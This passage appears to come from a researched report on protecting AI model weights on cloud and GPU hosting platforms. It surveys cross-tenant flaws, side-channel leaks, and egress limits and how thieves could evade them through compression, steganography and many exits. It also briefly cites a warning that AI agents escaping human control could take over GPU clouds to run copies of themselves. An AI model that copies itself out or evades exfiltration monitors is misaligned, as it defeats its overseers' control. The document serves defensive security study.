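SemiAnalysis profits from interest in the subject. It sells research subscriptions, data and consulting, invites licensing and partnership proposals for its ratings, and limited the last part of the audit to paying readers. The audit previewed the next edition of those ratings, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which reviewed 77 providers and gave 19 of them a medal. SemiAnalysis therefore has a reason to make its findings sound alarming, and the audit's title suggests that it did. But it also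 depends on providers for clusters to test, which may be a reason not to name them.

The medals are a poor guide to security. According to *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, SemiAnalysis grades providers relative to each other on ten criteria, including security, price and availability. A provider could therefore earn a good rating while falling short on isolation.

Some customers share the firm's low opinion. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in November 2026 that he had spoken to "top" GPU clouds that lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Wendell found only one provider he would trust with customers' workloads. His judgment is independent of the audit, but he gave no technical details that would confirm any particular finding.

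Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw a different danger in the audit. In a post that Nanos and colleagues reproduce, he warned that AI agents that escape human control could take over a GPU cloud to run more copies of themselves. A thief with stolen weights would also need processors to run them, and could get those processors from a badly protected GPU cloud.

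## Isolation failures at the largest clouds

Hugging Face, Replicate and the GPU clouds are newer than Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which have been isolating customers from one another for well over a decade. These three also sell access to frontier models and rent machines to some of the labs that make them. If tenants could reach each other only on small platforms, the owners of the most valuable weights could avoid the risk by choosing a large host.

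Researchers have also found ways to get from one customer's environment into another's on the largest clouds. In August 2021, Wiz disclosed ChaosDB, a flaw in an Azure database service that let its researchers obtain the keys to several thousand customers' databases. Microsoft switched off the faulty feature within 48 hours. A month later, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed Azurescape, which let a customer of Azure's container service escape their own container through a flaw that had been public since 2019, then take over a cluster running other customers' containers. Microsoft fixed that too. Neither finding involved AI models, but an attacker could probably have read any weights inside the containers on that cluster.

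### Managed AI services

The best-documented recent cases come from Vertex AI, Google's service for training and hosting models. In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described how one model on the service could copy others. The researchers deployed a model containing their own code. Google's service ran it under an identity that could read the other models in the same project, which let the researchers download all of those models' container images. They also copied adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's console did not let customers export these adapters.

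These were real weights, but they all belonged to one customer, Unit 42 itself. Google runs a customer's models in a "tenant project" dedicated to that customer's project, and the researchers never got into another customer's tenant project. An attacker would first have had to get into the victim's project, for example by publishing a poisoned model and waiting for someone at the company to deploy it. *ModeLeak* therefore shows a failure to separate one customer's models from each other, not a tenant escape. Google fixed the flaw and a related one in training jobs.

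*Pickle in the Middle* describes a way Unit 42 found in 2026 for one customer to obtain another's model. When a customer uploaded a model, Google's software library first copied it to a bucket, a named storage area in the cloud. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the library picked a predictable name and did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker who had claimed that name in advance would receive the model.

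The attacker could also swap the model for a malicious one within about two and a half seconds. Once the victim deployed it, the attacker's code would run on Google's serving machines and could read the victim's other deployed models. In their test environment, the researchers read a complete model this way, including its trained weights.

This is more direct evidence than any of the break-ins at smaller platforms, because the researchers demonstrated the whole path from an outside account to a readable model. But the attack worked only if the victim relied on the default bucket and had not yet used it in that region, and Unit 42 names just two affected versions of the library. The identity that exposed the other models had the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*, so Google had apparently not restricted it to a single model after the first report.

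Google had recently fixed a very similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. In February 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed that the tool had also used predictable bucket names, which could have let an attacker without an account run code across tenants and steal or poison their models. The flaw affected more than a hundred version numbers. VPN Central's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model* confirms that it is separate from the flaw Unit 42 reported to Google 13 days after the bulletin.

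AWS had made the same kind of mistake. The security firm Aqua showed in 2024 that six AWS services, including SageMaker, created storage buckets with predictable names that an attacker could claim first, according to Patch Day Alert's *Two AWS bugs you'd never have heard about*. Even strong isolation between machines doesn't protect weights that a customer's own software sends to someone else's storage.

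Other flaws put weights at risk less directly. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes how an attacker could steal the credentials of a user in another organization if that user clicked a button. The attacker could then have opened any weights that the user could open. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes a flaw in Apigee, a Google service for managing software interfaces, that could let an attacker read arbitrary files in other tenants' cloud storage. Weights in storage are ordinary files, so this flaw may have exposed them even though Apigee is unrelated to AI.

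In September 2025, a fault in Google's internal proxies also sent a limited number of replies from Claude and other outside companies' models to the wrong recipients, according to another page of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. Google's own Gemini models were unaffected. No attacker was involved, and the fault exposed the models' output rather than their weights.

Microsoft's disclosures are harder to assess. Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, had a flaw in August 2025 with the maximum severity score of 10. MITRE's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, classes it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them. Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's broader platform for AI applications, had a flaw with the same score in April 2026. Lutra Security's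 *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) shows that an attacker needed no login. Microsoft disclosed a second Foundry flaw in May (Microsoft, *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, 2026) and a second Azure OpenAI flaw in July.

Microsoft wrote in the July entry, *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, that it had already fixed the problem and was disclosing it for transparency. But the entries give little beyond a class of flaw and a score. The two top scores mean that Microsoft expected a serious loss of confidentiality reaching beyond the faulty component, which could expose customers' prompts, credentials or the models themselves. These may be the managed-service flaws that matter most to a frontier lab, and outsiders know the least about them.

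The flaws in Amazon's AI services that researchers and AWS published in 2026 mostly stayed within one customer's account. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) describes two flaws that weakened SageMaker's checks for altered models. An attacker could exploit them only with existing permissions in the victim's account. Unit 42 found that a default setup on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents, gave agents such broad permissions that one could read the stored conversations of another agent belonging to the same customer.

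### Azure's identity system

Microsoft's business customers use Entra ID to log in their staff and programs and to control who can manage their Azure resources. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that let him act as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any customer's directory. He describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025).

The flaw involved actor tokens, credentials that Microsoft's own services use to act on a user's behalf. An old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from, so a token from Mollema's test account worked on other organizations' accounts. He tried it only on accounts he was allowed to use. This flaw also received a severity score of 10, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*.

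An attacker could have used the flaw to reach weights on Azure. A company's administrator can grant themselves rights over its Azure resources, including storage and virtual machines. Even if Alder, the company with the hospital-scan model, had rented a whole physical server on Azure to avoid sharing one, the attacker could have logged in as its administrator and used the same controls as its staff.

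Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after Mollema reported it, and found no sign of abuse in its own records. But an intruder could have read a company's directory without leaving any log, so this is weak reassurance for some of the exposed data. Taking weights would have been riskier, because the intruder would have had to change permissions or create accounts. Such changes usually appear in the victim's audit log, although they would have looked like a real administrator's.

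Mollema also noted that Microsoft's own directory would probably have been among the first compromised, because its consultants often have guest accounts with customers. He did not establish what an intruder could have reached from there, so the flaw's consequences for the models Microsoft itself serves are unknown.

### Leaks through a shared processor

Virtual machines belonging to different customers often run on the same processor. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, showed that one such machine could read another's memory on Google Cloud.

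Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory beside each core. L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw discovered in 2018, lets a virtual machine on older Intel processors read data left in that cache. Fully repairing the flaw in software would slow the machines too much. The cloud providers instead clear the cache before a customer's virtual machine runs, and prevent different customers from sharing a core at the same time.

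These measures stop one virtual machine from reading another's data directly, but the hypervisor still shares a core with each customer. The researchers combined the old flaw with a common code pattern in the hypervisor that seemed harmless by itself. Their requests triggered a misprediction in the hypervisor that loaded memory they chose into the cache, where they could read it.

The researchers tried to steal the private key of a web server in a second virtual machine. On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, taking 14 hours on average. When the researchers put the server under heavy load to imitate a busy cloud, all ten attempts succeeded in about the same time. The researchers controlled both virtual machines and ran them on servers rented for their sole use, but both cloud providers confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software. Neither provider's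 monitoring detected anything over several months.

On AWS, the attack revealed that the target machines existed but could not read their memory. AWS removes customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor cannot load it even when the processor guesses wrong. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on AWS's current system was not at risk.

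For weights, the speed of the leak matters more than its reach. The attack read about one byte per second, so copying a terabyte of weights would take about 32,000 years, and copying a 16-gigabyte model about 500. Secrets are much smaller, and once the attack had found the web server, it extracted the server's key in less than half an hour. A thief could use a stolen decryption key or storage password to fetch the weights some other way.

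The flaw is also absent from the newer processors in most recent GPU servers, but those processors have other flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google told customers in November to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. These flaws could leak data between programs inside one virtual machine, so they don't give one customer access to another's data.

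### What the largest clouds do better

Virtual machine isolation on the largest clouds has held up better than container isolation on smaller platforms. AWS's Nitro System moves much of the storage, networking and virtualization work onto dedicated hardware, leaving only a minimal hypervisor on the server. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, the design also keeps customers from sharing a core's caches at the same time.

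Much of the evidence for these designs comes from the cloud providers themselves, but the Amsterdam attack was an outside test of one design, which removes customers' memory from the hypervisor. Hertogh and colleagues did not check whether customers' data might remain elsewhere, such as in the hypervisor's input and output buffers. Google later added a similar protection, called address space isolation, to its vulnerable machines.

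AWS has since added a small hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, described in Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. AWS has mathematically proved that this component keeps one virtual machine from reading or changing another's private data. The proof covers the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it can't rule out leaks caused by the processor. The component is also available only on machines with Amazon's own Graviton5 processor, which excludes the many GPU servers built around Intel or AMD processors.

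Google limits how far an intruder can move inside its systems. *StubZero* (2026) describes how the researcher brutecat and a colleague found a way to send requests inside Google's production environment while posing as one of Google's own services. Google classified this as running code there, and its first fix missed several duplicate entry points. But each internal service has a list of which identities may call which functions, so a single stolen identity cannot reach everything. According to Cyber Security News, Google told Unit 42 that attackers could not alter the base images its production systems use. Hugging Face's shared registry lacked this protection in 2024.

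Google also pays researchers to look for such flaws. It paid $148,337 for *StubZero* and, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*, $151,515 for the processor leak. CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025) reports that Amazon helped fund the Amsterdam research. SemiAnalysis found that such payments are rare among GPU clouds.

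The largest clouds are not always faster at fixing what researchers report, however.

| Flaw | Reported | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID actor tokens | July 14, 2025 | Microsoft fixed it on July 17 | 3 days |
| Vertex AI model uploads | March 5, 2026 | Google made a first fix on March 31 and a second on April 15 | 41 days |
| Vertex AI Workbench | November 23, 2025 | Google confirmed a fix on February 17, 2026 | Up to 86 days |
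| Bedrock AgentCore sandbox | September 1, 2025 | AWS withdrew its fix and changed the documentation | No lasting fix |

Replicate blocked Wiz's first attack within a day. The AgentCore case is a dispute about what AWS had promised. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) records that the sandbox was supposed to cut an agent's code off from the network, but the code could still send data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, AWS now says the sandbox allows DNS lookups and recommends a stricter mode to customers who need full isolation.

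Break-ins have been more common at smaller companies. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, none of them among the three largest clouds. The number of published flaws is a much worse basis for comparison. Bounties attract researchers to Google, so its long list of flaws does not show that it is less secure than AWS, or than a GPU cloud that nobody has examined.

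## When a broken boundary becomes stolen weights

Reports of tenant escapes often mention "access to models", which can mean seeing that a model exists, reading its prompts and replies, using it, changing it, or copying its weights. Each requires different access and causes a different problem for the owner.

| What the intruder does | Access needed | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
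| Sees that a model exists | A cluster listing, a shared dashboard or a badly divided network | Close the gap, though the intruder keeps what they learned |
| Reads prompts and replies | A shared queue, unencrypted traffic, logs or the serving program's memory | Close the gap and warn the people affected |
| Uses the model | A stolen access token, or a way to add requests to its queue | Replace the token, which ends the use |
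| Changes the model or its replies | Permission to write to the registry, storage or serving system | Restore a clean copy and trace the altered replies |
| Copies the weights | Permission to read the files, or control of a server that has loaded them, plus a way to send them out | Nothing that stops the thief from running the copy |

An intruder can have one kind of access without the others, as in the case of Replicate's shared queue. Similarly, someone with permission to overwrite a model may not have permission to download it.

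Using a model in place is less harmful than copying it, because the intruder depends on the owner's machines and loses access when the owner notices. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes unmonitored use as considerably less bad than theft, though still capable of causing huge problems. An intruder could also train an imitation on the model's replies (distillation), but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) notes that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. Distillation also doesn't require a break-in, since any paying customer can collect replies.

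### Keys can be replaced, but weights cannot

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face revoked the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, but an owner has no similar way to disable a copied model. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

A watermark can help an owner trace a theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a small model, enough to record where and when someone made that copy. The label survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. An owner who finds a labeled copy could identify the server that leaked it and go to court, but the thief's other copies would keep working.

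A frontier model loses value as competitors release better ones, so a thief who needs a year to copy it may end up with something obsolete. The hospital-scan model from Alder, the invented company, might hold its value longer if few others have the data to train a similar one.

### Why encrypted storage does not stop the copying

Clouds commonly encrypt the files they store, but this does not stop an intruder who has taken over the machine that serves the model.

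When Alder's server starts, it presents a credential to the storage service, which checks it, decrypts the files and sends them. An intruder on the server who presents the same credential gets the decrypted files too. Alder could encrypt the files itself and keep the key elsewhere, but the server would then need a credential to fetch the key, and the intruder could also use that.

An intruder who finds no useful credential can still read the weights from memory, where the processor needs them unencrypted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, therefore calls for tamper protection around an AI chip's computing cores and memory. Confidential computing can also help because, unlike ordinary storage encryption, it withholds the key until a machine proves which software it is running.

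Once an intruder can read the weights, the remaining obstacle is getting them out.

### How long the copying takes

The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. One trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data center, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second, it takes 9.3 days.

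Many proprietary models are far smaller. A company that fine-tunes an existing model often leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its changes in an adapter. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues describe the usual method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). For a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapter stores two thin tables, one *d* by *r* and one *r* by *k*, whose product gives the change to each weight. The number *r* is called the rank. The adapter therefore needs *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*.

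Suppose the rank is 16 and each table is 8,192 by 8,192. The adapter stores 262,144 weights for each table, which itself holds 67 million. If the adapter changes four such tables in each of the model's 80 layers, it contains about 84 million weights, which take up 168 megabytes at two bytes each.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
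| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 8 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 2.1 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| The adapter, 2 bytes per weight | 168 megabytes | 1.3 seconds | 134 seconds |

An adapter works only with the model it modifies. If that model is openly available, a thief can download it legally and needs to steal only the adapter.

A speed limit that would delay the theft of a frontier model for more than a week would therefore delay the theft of the adapter for about two minutes. To delay it for 9.3 days, the adapter's owner would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 1.7 kilobits per second. Brown and colleagues count an average English word as six characters, including the space, at eight bits each, so this limit would allow about 35 words per second for all users together, which is too slow for a service with more than a few simultaneous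 users. The ten-megabit limit allows about 200,000 words per second.

Limits on outgoing traffic thus protect large models far better than small proprietary ones. They protect passwords and decryption keys even less, because these fit in a single message. RAND says in a later report that algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, can similarly leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

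### How a limit on outgoing traffic works

To use this defense, a company puts the machines holding the weights behind a few network exits and limits how fast data can leave through them. It can then block and investigate traffic that exceeds what users normally need. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls of this kind. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of Anthropic's other security. Setting up the controls also forced Anthropic to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

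The defense's main advantage is that it does not depend on how the intruder got in. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only ten gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes over its network. This is especially useful because the known escapes broke many different boundaries.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. They say the method depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. Their draft covers models that a lab uses internally, on a network with no outside connections. Researchers there can keep most of the output inside, while a popular public service has to send out much more.

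Redwood Research cites a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At 48 bits per word, that is 600 gigabytes. If outbound data were capped just high enough to allow that much text, a thief using the whole connection could still copy out a one-terabyte model in less than two days. This would cut off the service's users, but it suggests that stealing a model may not require sending much more data than the service normally does.

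Redwood Research's solution is to compress the replies. The owner places a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the limit. The weaker model predicts each next token of the reply, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. In a small experiment, this took less than one bit per token. At a hoped-for 0.1 bits per token, a future model could write a short book for every person on Earth while sending out only about ten terabytes, a tenth of that model's assumed size. The proposal gave only a 25 percent chance that the method could cheaply force thieves to steal the weights physically, such as by carrying out a storage device.

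Rinberg and colleagues have since tested stronger compression. Using adapters trained on particular subjects, they losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size. In their most extreme method, a small model outside the limit sends ten yes-or-no questions to a large model inside it, and only the ten one-bit answers leave. On problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not, this raised the small model's success rate from zero to between 23 and 72 percent on easier tests and between 7 and 38 percent on harder ones. But on the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its work rather than from the large model's answers.

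Small models that many people use are the hardest to protect this way. Companies make them because they are cheap to run, then have them generate far more text than a frontier model would. A thief benefits from both the smaller model and the greater volume of necessary traffic.

### Compression of the stolen model

The thief can compress the weights too. The usual compression methods preserve a model's ability to answer quickly, but a thief can accept a file that needs repair before use. Brown and colleagues grouped a model's weights, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns, then briefly trained the damaged model to restore its abilities.

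Compression reduced a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, the model answered 54.9 percent of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent before compression. The repair used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training.

The results for larger models are less certain. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when it was reduced to about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received much less repair training. The paper also suggests that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but this estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the model still worked. A thief could probably shrink a frontier model severalfold, but nobody has published a test showing that one still works after the largest reductions.

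To estimate the effect, Brown and colleagues imagined an intruder who controls a server but can send data only inside the model's normal replies. Hiding data in ordinary-looking text or images is called steganography. The intruder opens accounts on the service, collects the replies and extracts the hidden pieces. The time in days is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the intruder controls, and *s* is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data.

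The table applies the formula to a 3.6-terabyte model, using their highest assumptions for the intruder, which are 200,000 accounts and stolen data making up a tenth of each reply.

| What each user receives per day | Full model | Model compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The text, the image and half an hour of audio | 6 days | 4½ hours |

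The kind of output a service sends matters as much as compression. A text service remains fairly well protected even if the thief compresses the model, while a service that sends audio has little protection. An owner can reduce this difference by generating images and audio on separate machines and limiting the traffic between those machines and the servers that hold the language model's weights. The thief would then have to fit the stolen data into the text.

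### Many exits at once

A limit on how fast each server can send data out can fail to prevent theft even if every server obeys it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send only 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at ten megabits per second. The limit therefore has to apply to the total leaving the data center. If the owner runs the same model in ten data centers, each with its own limit of ten megabits per second, an intruder who copies a tenth of the weights from each needs about 22 hours instead of 9.3 days.

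Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the replies as well. Language models choose their words partly at random, but a second machine with the same random numbers can rerun the request to find which words the model should have chosen. Small differences in hardware sometimes change a word, so the checker flags words that these differences are unlikely to explain. In tests with a model of 30 billion weights, this reduced the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5 percent, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower unless the intruder risked detection.

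The check covers only data hidden in replies. It does not stop an intruder from sending the weights through a backup system or downloading them directly from storage. The owner can apply limits only to the copies it knows about.

### Copying inside the same cloud

A thief may be able to steal the weights without sending them out of the cloud. MITRE ATT&CK's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' methods, describes how intruders move data to another account with the same provider. They can share a disk snapshot, export a backup or change a storage bucket's permissions. The transfer uses the provider's internal network, so an owner who monitors only traffic leaving the cloud may miss it. The entry notes that intruders have done this in real incidents.

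The thief could then download the weights from their own account, where the owner's limit does not apply, or rent GPUs from the same provider to run the model. MITRE ATT&CK recommends blocking transfers to untrusted networks and restricting who can share data outside the organization.

A tenant escape makes this problem worse, because the intruder is already a customer. Suppose Birch, the invented chatbot company, breaks out of its container and finds Alder's weights on the same server. Birch could copy them into its own storage and send them out over its own connection. Even if Alder had set a strict limit on its own service, the stolen data would bypass it. Only the platform could stop the transfer, by limiting or inspecting Birch's traffic as well. Platforms whose customers regularly move large models and datasets would struggle to set a limit that stopped theft without also blocking legitimate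 transfers.

### Changing a model without stealing it

An intruder can do serious damage without copying any weights. If they can write to a registry, they can replace a model's image, and every server that later downloads it will run the altered version. If they control the serving system, they can alter requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach customers, without changing the model itself. Wiz found the first kind of opening at Hugging Face and the second at Replicate.

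Limits on outgoing traffic do not prevent tampering, because tampering doesn't require moving much data out. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it either. Models with public weights are also at risk, as with the exposed inference provider that Nanos and colleagues found.

RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights and treat protection against tampering as a separate matter. A host could therefore reach a high level and still be vulnerable to an intruder who alters the model's replies. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes model integrity a goal alongside confidentiality. It requires all code on the machines that hold the weights to be tested and cryptographically signed, so that those machines reject altered or unapproved code.

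A signature shows that a file has not changed since its owner signed it, but not that a reply reached the customer unchanged. An intruder who fully controls a server may also be able to switch off the signature check. Rinberg and colleagues propose rerunning requests on a second machine to catch thieves. This could also reveal altered replies, because they would differ from what the model should have written. It only works if the second machine has a clean copy of the model and the intruder can't reach it.

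An owner with a clean copy can replace an altered model in minutes, but finding out when the change happened and whom it affected may take much longer. If Birch had altered Alder's model on a Tuesday and Alder had noticed on Friday, the hospitals would have to re-examine every scan from those days.

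## How frontier labs' serving systems differ

Unlike tenants of a hosting platform, a lab's users normally cannot run their own programs alongside its models. Whether this stops them from reaching the weights depends on where the lab runs the model and what else runs nearby. The labs and their suppliers have published some of these details.

### Rented clusters

Google serves its Gemini models largely from its own data centers, on chips it designed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the largest clouds and from GPU clouds. Nanos and colleagues list all three labs among the companies that rent from GPU clouds, so even Google does some of its work on other companies' machines, but they don't specify which work. A lab might train a model on a rented cluster and serve it from somewhere else, but the weights would still be on the rented cluster during training.

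According to the same audit, frontier labs rent whole clusters of bare metal and insist on "zero-trust" policies, under which being inside the network gives a person or machine no special access. They also generally limit the cloud's operator to read-only access, so the operator can see that a GPU is failing but cannot start a program on the server or change its software.

This is plausible, since SemiAnalysis interviews providers and their customers, but the audit cites no contract or lab document. It also doesn't specify what the operator can read. Temperature readings and error counts would be almost useless to a thief, but someone with permission to read a server's disks or memory could copy the weights.

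In the audit's worst result, tenants shared a cluster and its control plane. A lab that rents a whole cluster and runs its own control plane avoids the fault behind that result, but it still depends on the GPU cloud to divide the network correctly and to clean network cards that earlier tenants may have altered.

### Copies in partner clouds

Labs also place copies of their models with clouds that sell access to them. Amazon Bedrock offers some of the most capable models available. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. One serving engine handles the latest GPT and Claude models as well as openly available ones, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*.

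In an older Amazon description of Bedrock, quoted in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, each lab uploads its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock's account is allowed to call the models there, but the escrow account has no permissions in Bedrock's account. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes a dedicated deployment account for each lab, which the lab cannot access.

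Amazon presents this as protection for customers, because it keeps labs such as Anthropic from reading what Bedrock's users type. It also stops Anthropic from entering the account that holds its own weights to check on them. If an intruder steals a credential for one lab's account, the separation between labs should prevent its use on another's.

Amazon's newer engine, Mantle, is meant to keep out Amazon's own staff too. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* promises that no operator from AWS, the customer or the lab can access customers' data. For weights, it says only that the services handling them run on machines with a security component that records which software has started and signs the record, so that another system can check for changes. This makes it harder to install altered software unnoticed, but it does not show a lab which people or programs can read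 the stored weights.

Anthony Liguori of AWS told VentureBeat, in *Amazon's OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*, that the "whole environment" hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 "is zero operator access". If that is right, an intruder who stole an AWS engineer's password could not use it to log in to those machines.

The promise about customers' data has exceptions. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, along with suspicious traffic to most of OpenAI's models. AWS's *Data retention* says that some labs require Amazon's staff to review inputs and outputs. These exceptions cover prompts and replies, so they don't give reviewers access to weights.

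Amazon also sells Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS. It uses Amazon's login, billing and audit records, but AWS (2026) explains that Anthropic, not Amazon, operates the service and that it processes requests "outside the AWS security boundary". This description doesn't establish who owns the machines, which Anthropic could be renting from Amazon or another company.

Google sells Claude through Vertex AI, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry. In September 2025, a fault on Google Cloud sent some of Claude's replies to the wrong recipients but did not affect Gemini. Google Cloud apparently routed requests for outside models differently from requests for Google's own, so a lab cannot assume that its models get the same protection as the cloud provider's.

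### Four differences from the platforms that failed

| | Platforms with known escapes | A lab's own service | A copy in a partner cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers run code beside the weights? | Yes, as part of the service | Only by exploiting a flaw | Only by exploiting a flaw |
| Do strangers share the machines? | Often, with their own programs | No other tenant does on rented bare metal, but users share the serving program | Users share the serving engine; each lab has its own account on Bedrock |
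| Who holds the control-plane credentials? | The platform, sometimes where an escaped program can find them | Mainly the lab | The cloud |
| How many sites hold copies? | Those of one platform | Every data center that serves the model | More sites for each cloud that sells it |

The labs' biggest advantage is that they can avoid running customers' code. A lab that accepts only requests to a model can fix a flaw that lets a request run code, whereas a hosting platform has to run its customers' models, which can contain code.

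The advantage applies mainly to the first step of a break-in. Public documents do not show how well the labs' serving systems would resist an intruder who got past that step.

*Shared machines.* Most of the known escapes start from a tenant's program, so they can't begin if no other tenant's program runs on the lab's servers. Attacks like the Amsterdam researchers' memory leak also become much harder, because the attacker's virtual machine must run on the same processor as the victim's.

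On a cluster that the lab manages, an intruder cannot obtain control-plane credentials by breaking out of another tenant's container. The likelier targets are the lab's employees and automated programs. On Bedrock, the likelier targets are the cloud provider's staff and software, and the lab has to rely on controls it does not run.

*Copies.* Frontier labs have more copies of their weights to protect than Alder, the invented company with the hospital-scan model, which might need a few on one platform. OpenAI's reported 100 billion words a day averages about 1.2 million words a second. If we assume one copy can write 2,000 words a second across all its users, that volume would take about 580 copies. OpenAI could keep them all in one place, but it buys computing from at least four suppliers, and Bedrock needs copies too. An intruder needs to steal only one copy, so security at the least secure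 site matters more than the average.

### How Cloudflare leaked text without an attacker

Users of a text service share machines differently from tenants of a hosting platform. Reading a large model's weights from memory takes so long that the serving program uses each read to process many users' requests at once. These requests share one program, with no container or virtual machine separating them. If the program mixes up their data, one user can receive another's.

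Cloudflare, a network company, also sells access to openly available models through a service called Workers AI. Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, 155 replies from one of these models, GLM-5.3, contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a wrong setting that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

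The data came from the key-value (KV) cache. For every token in a prompt, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again for each new word of its reply. The serving program stores them in GPU memory so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The weights are the same for every user, but each request has its own part of the cache, whose contents depend on what that user wrote.

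Cloudflare splits the work between two groups of GPUs (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*). The first group reads the prompt and fills the cache, which is then sent over the network to the second group, where the model writes the reply. To save time, the program leaves old data in a block of cache memory after a request ends, until a new request overwrites it. This is safe as long as nothing reads the block before then.

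Cloudflare let customers send prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group's cache had room for only 681,280. The company knew about the gap before launch and expected SGLang to reject prompts too long for the cache. SGLang marked these prompts as rejected and replaced each with a one-token placeholder. But a later check tested only whether a request had finished, so the rejected requests continued to the second group.

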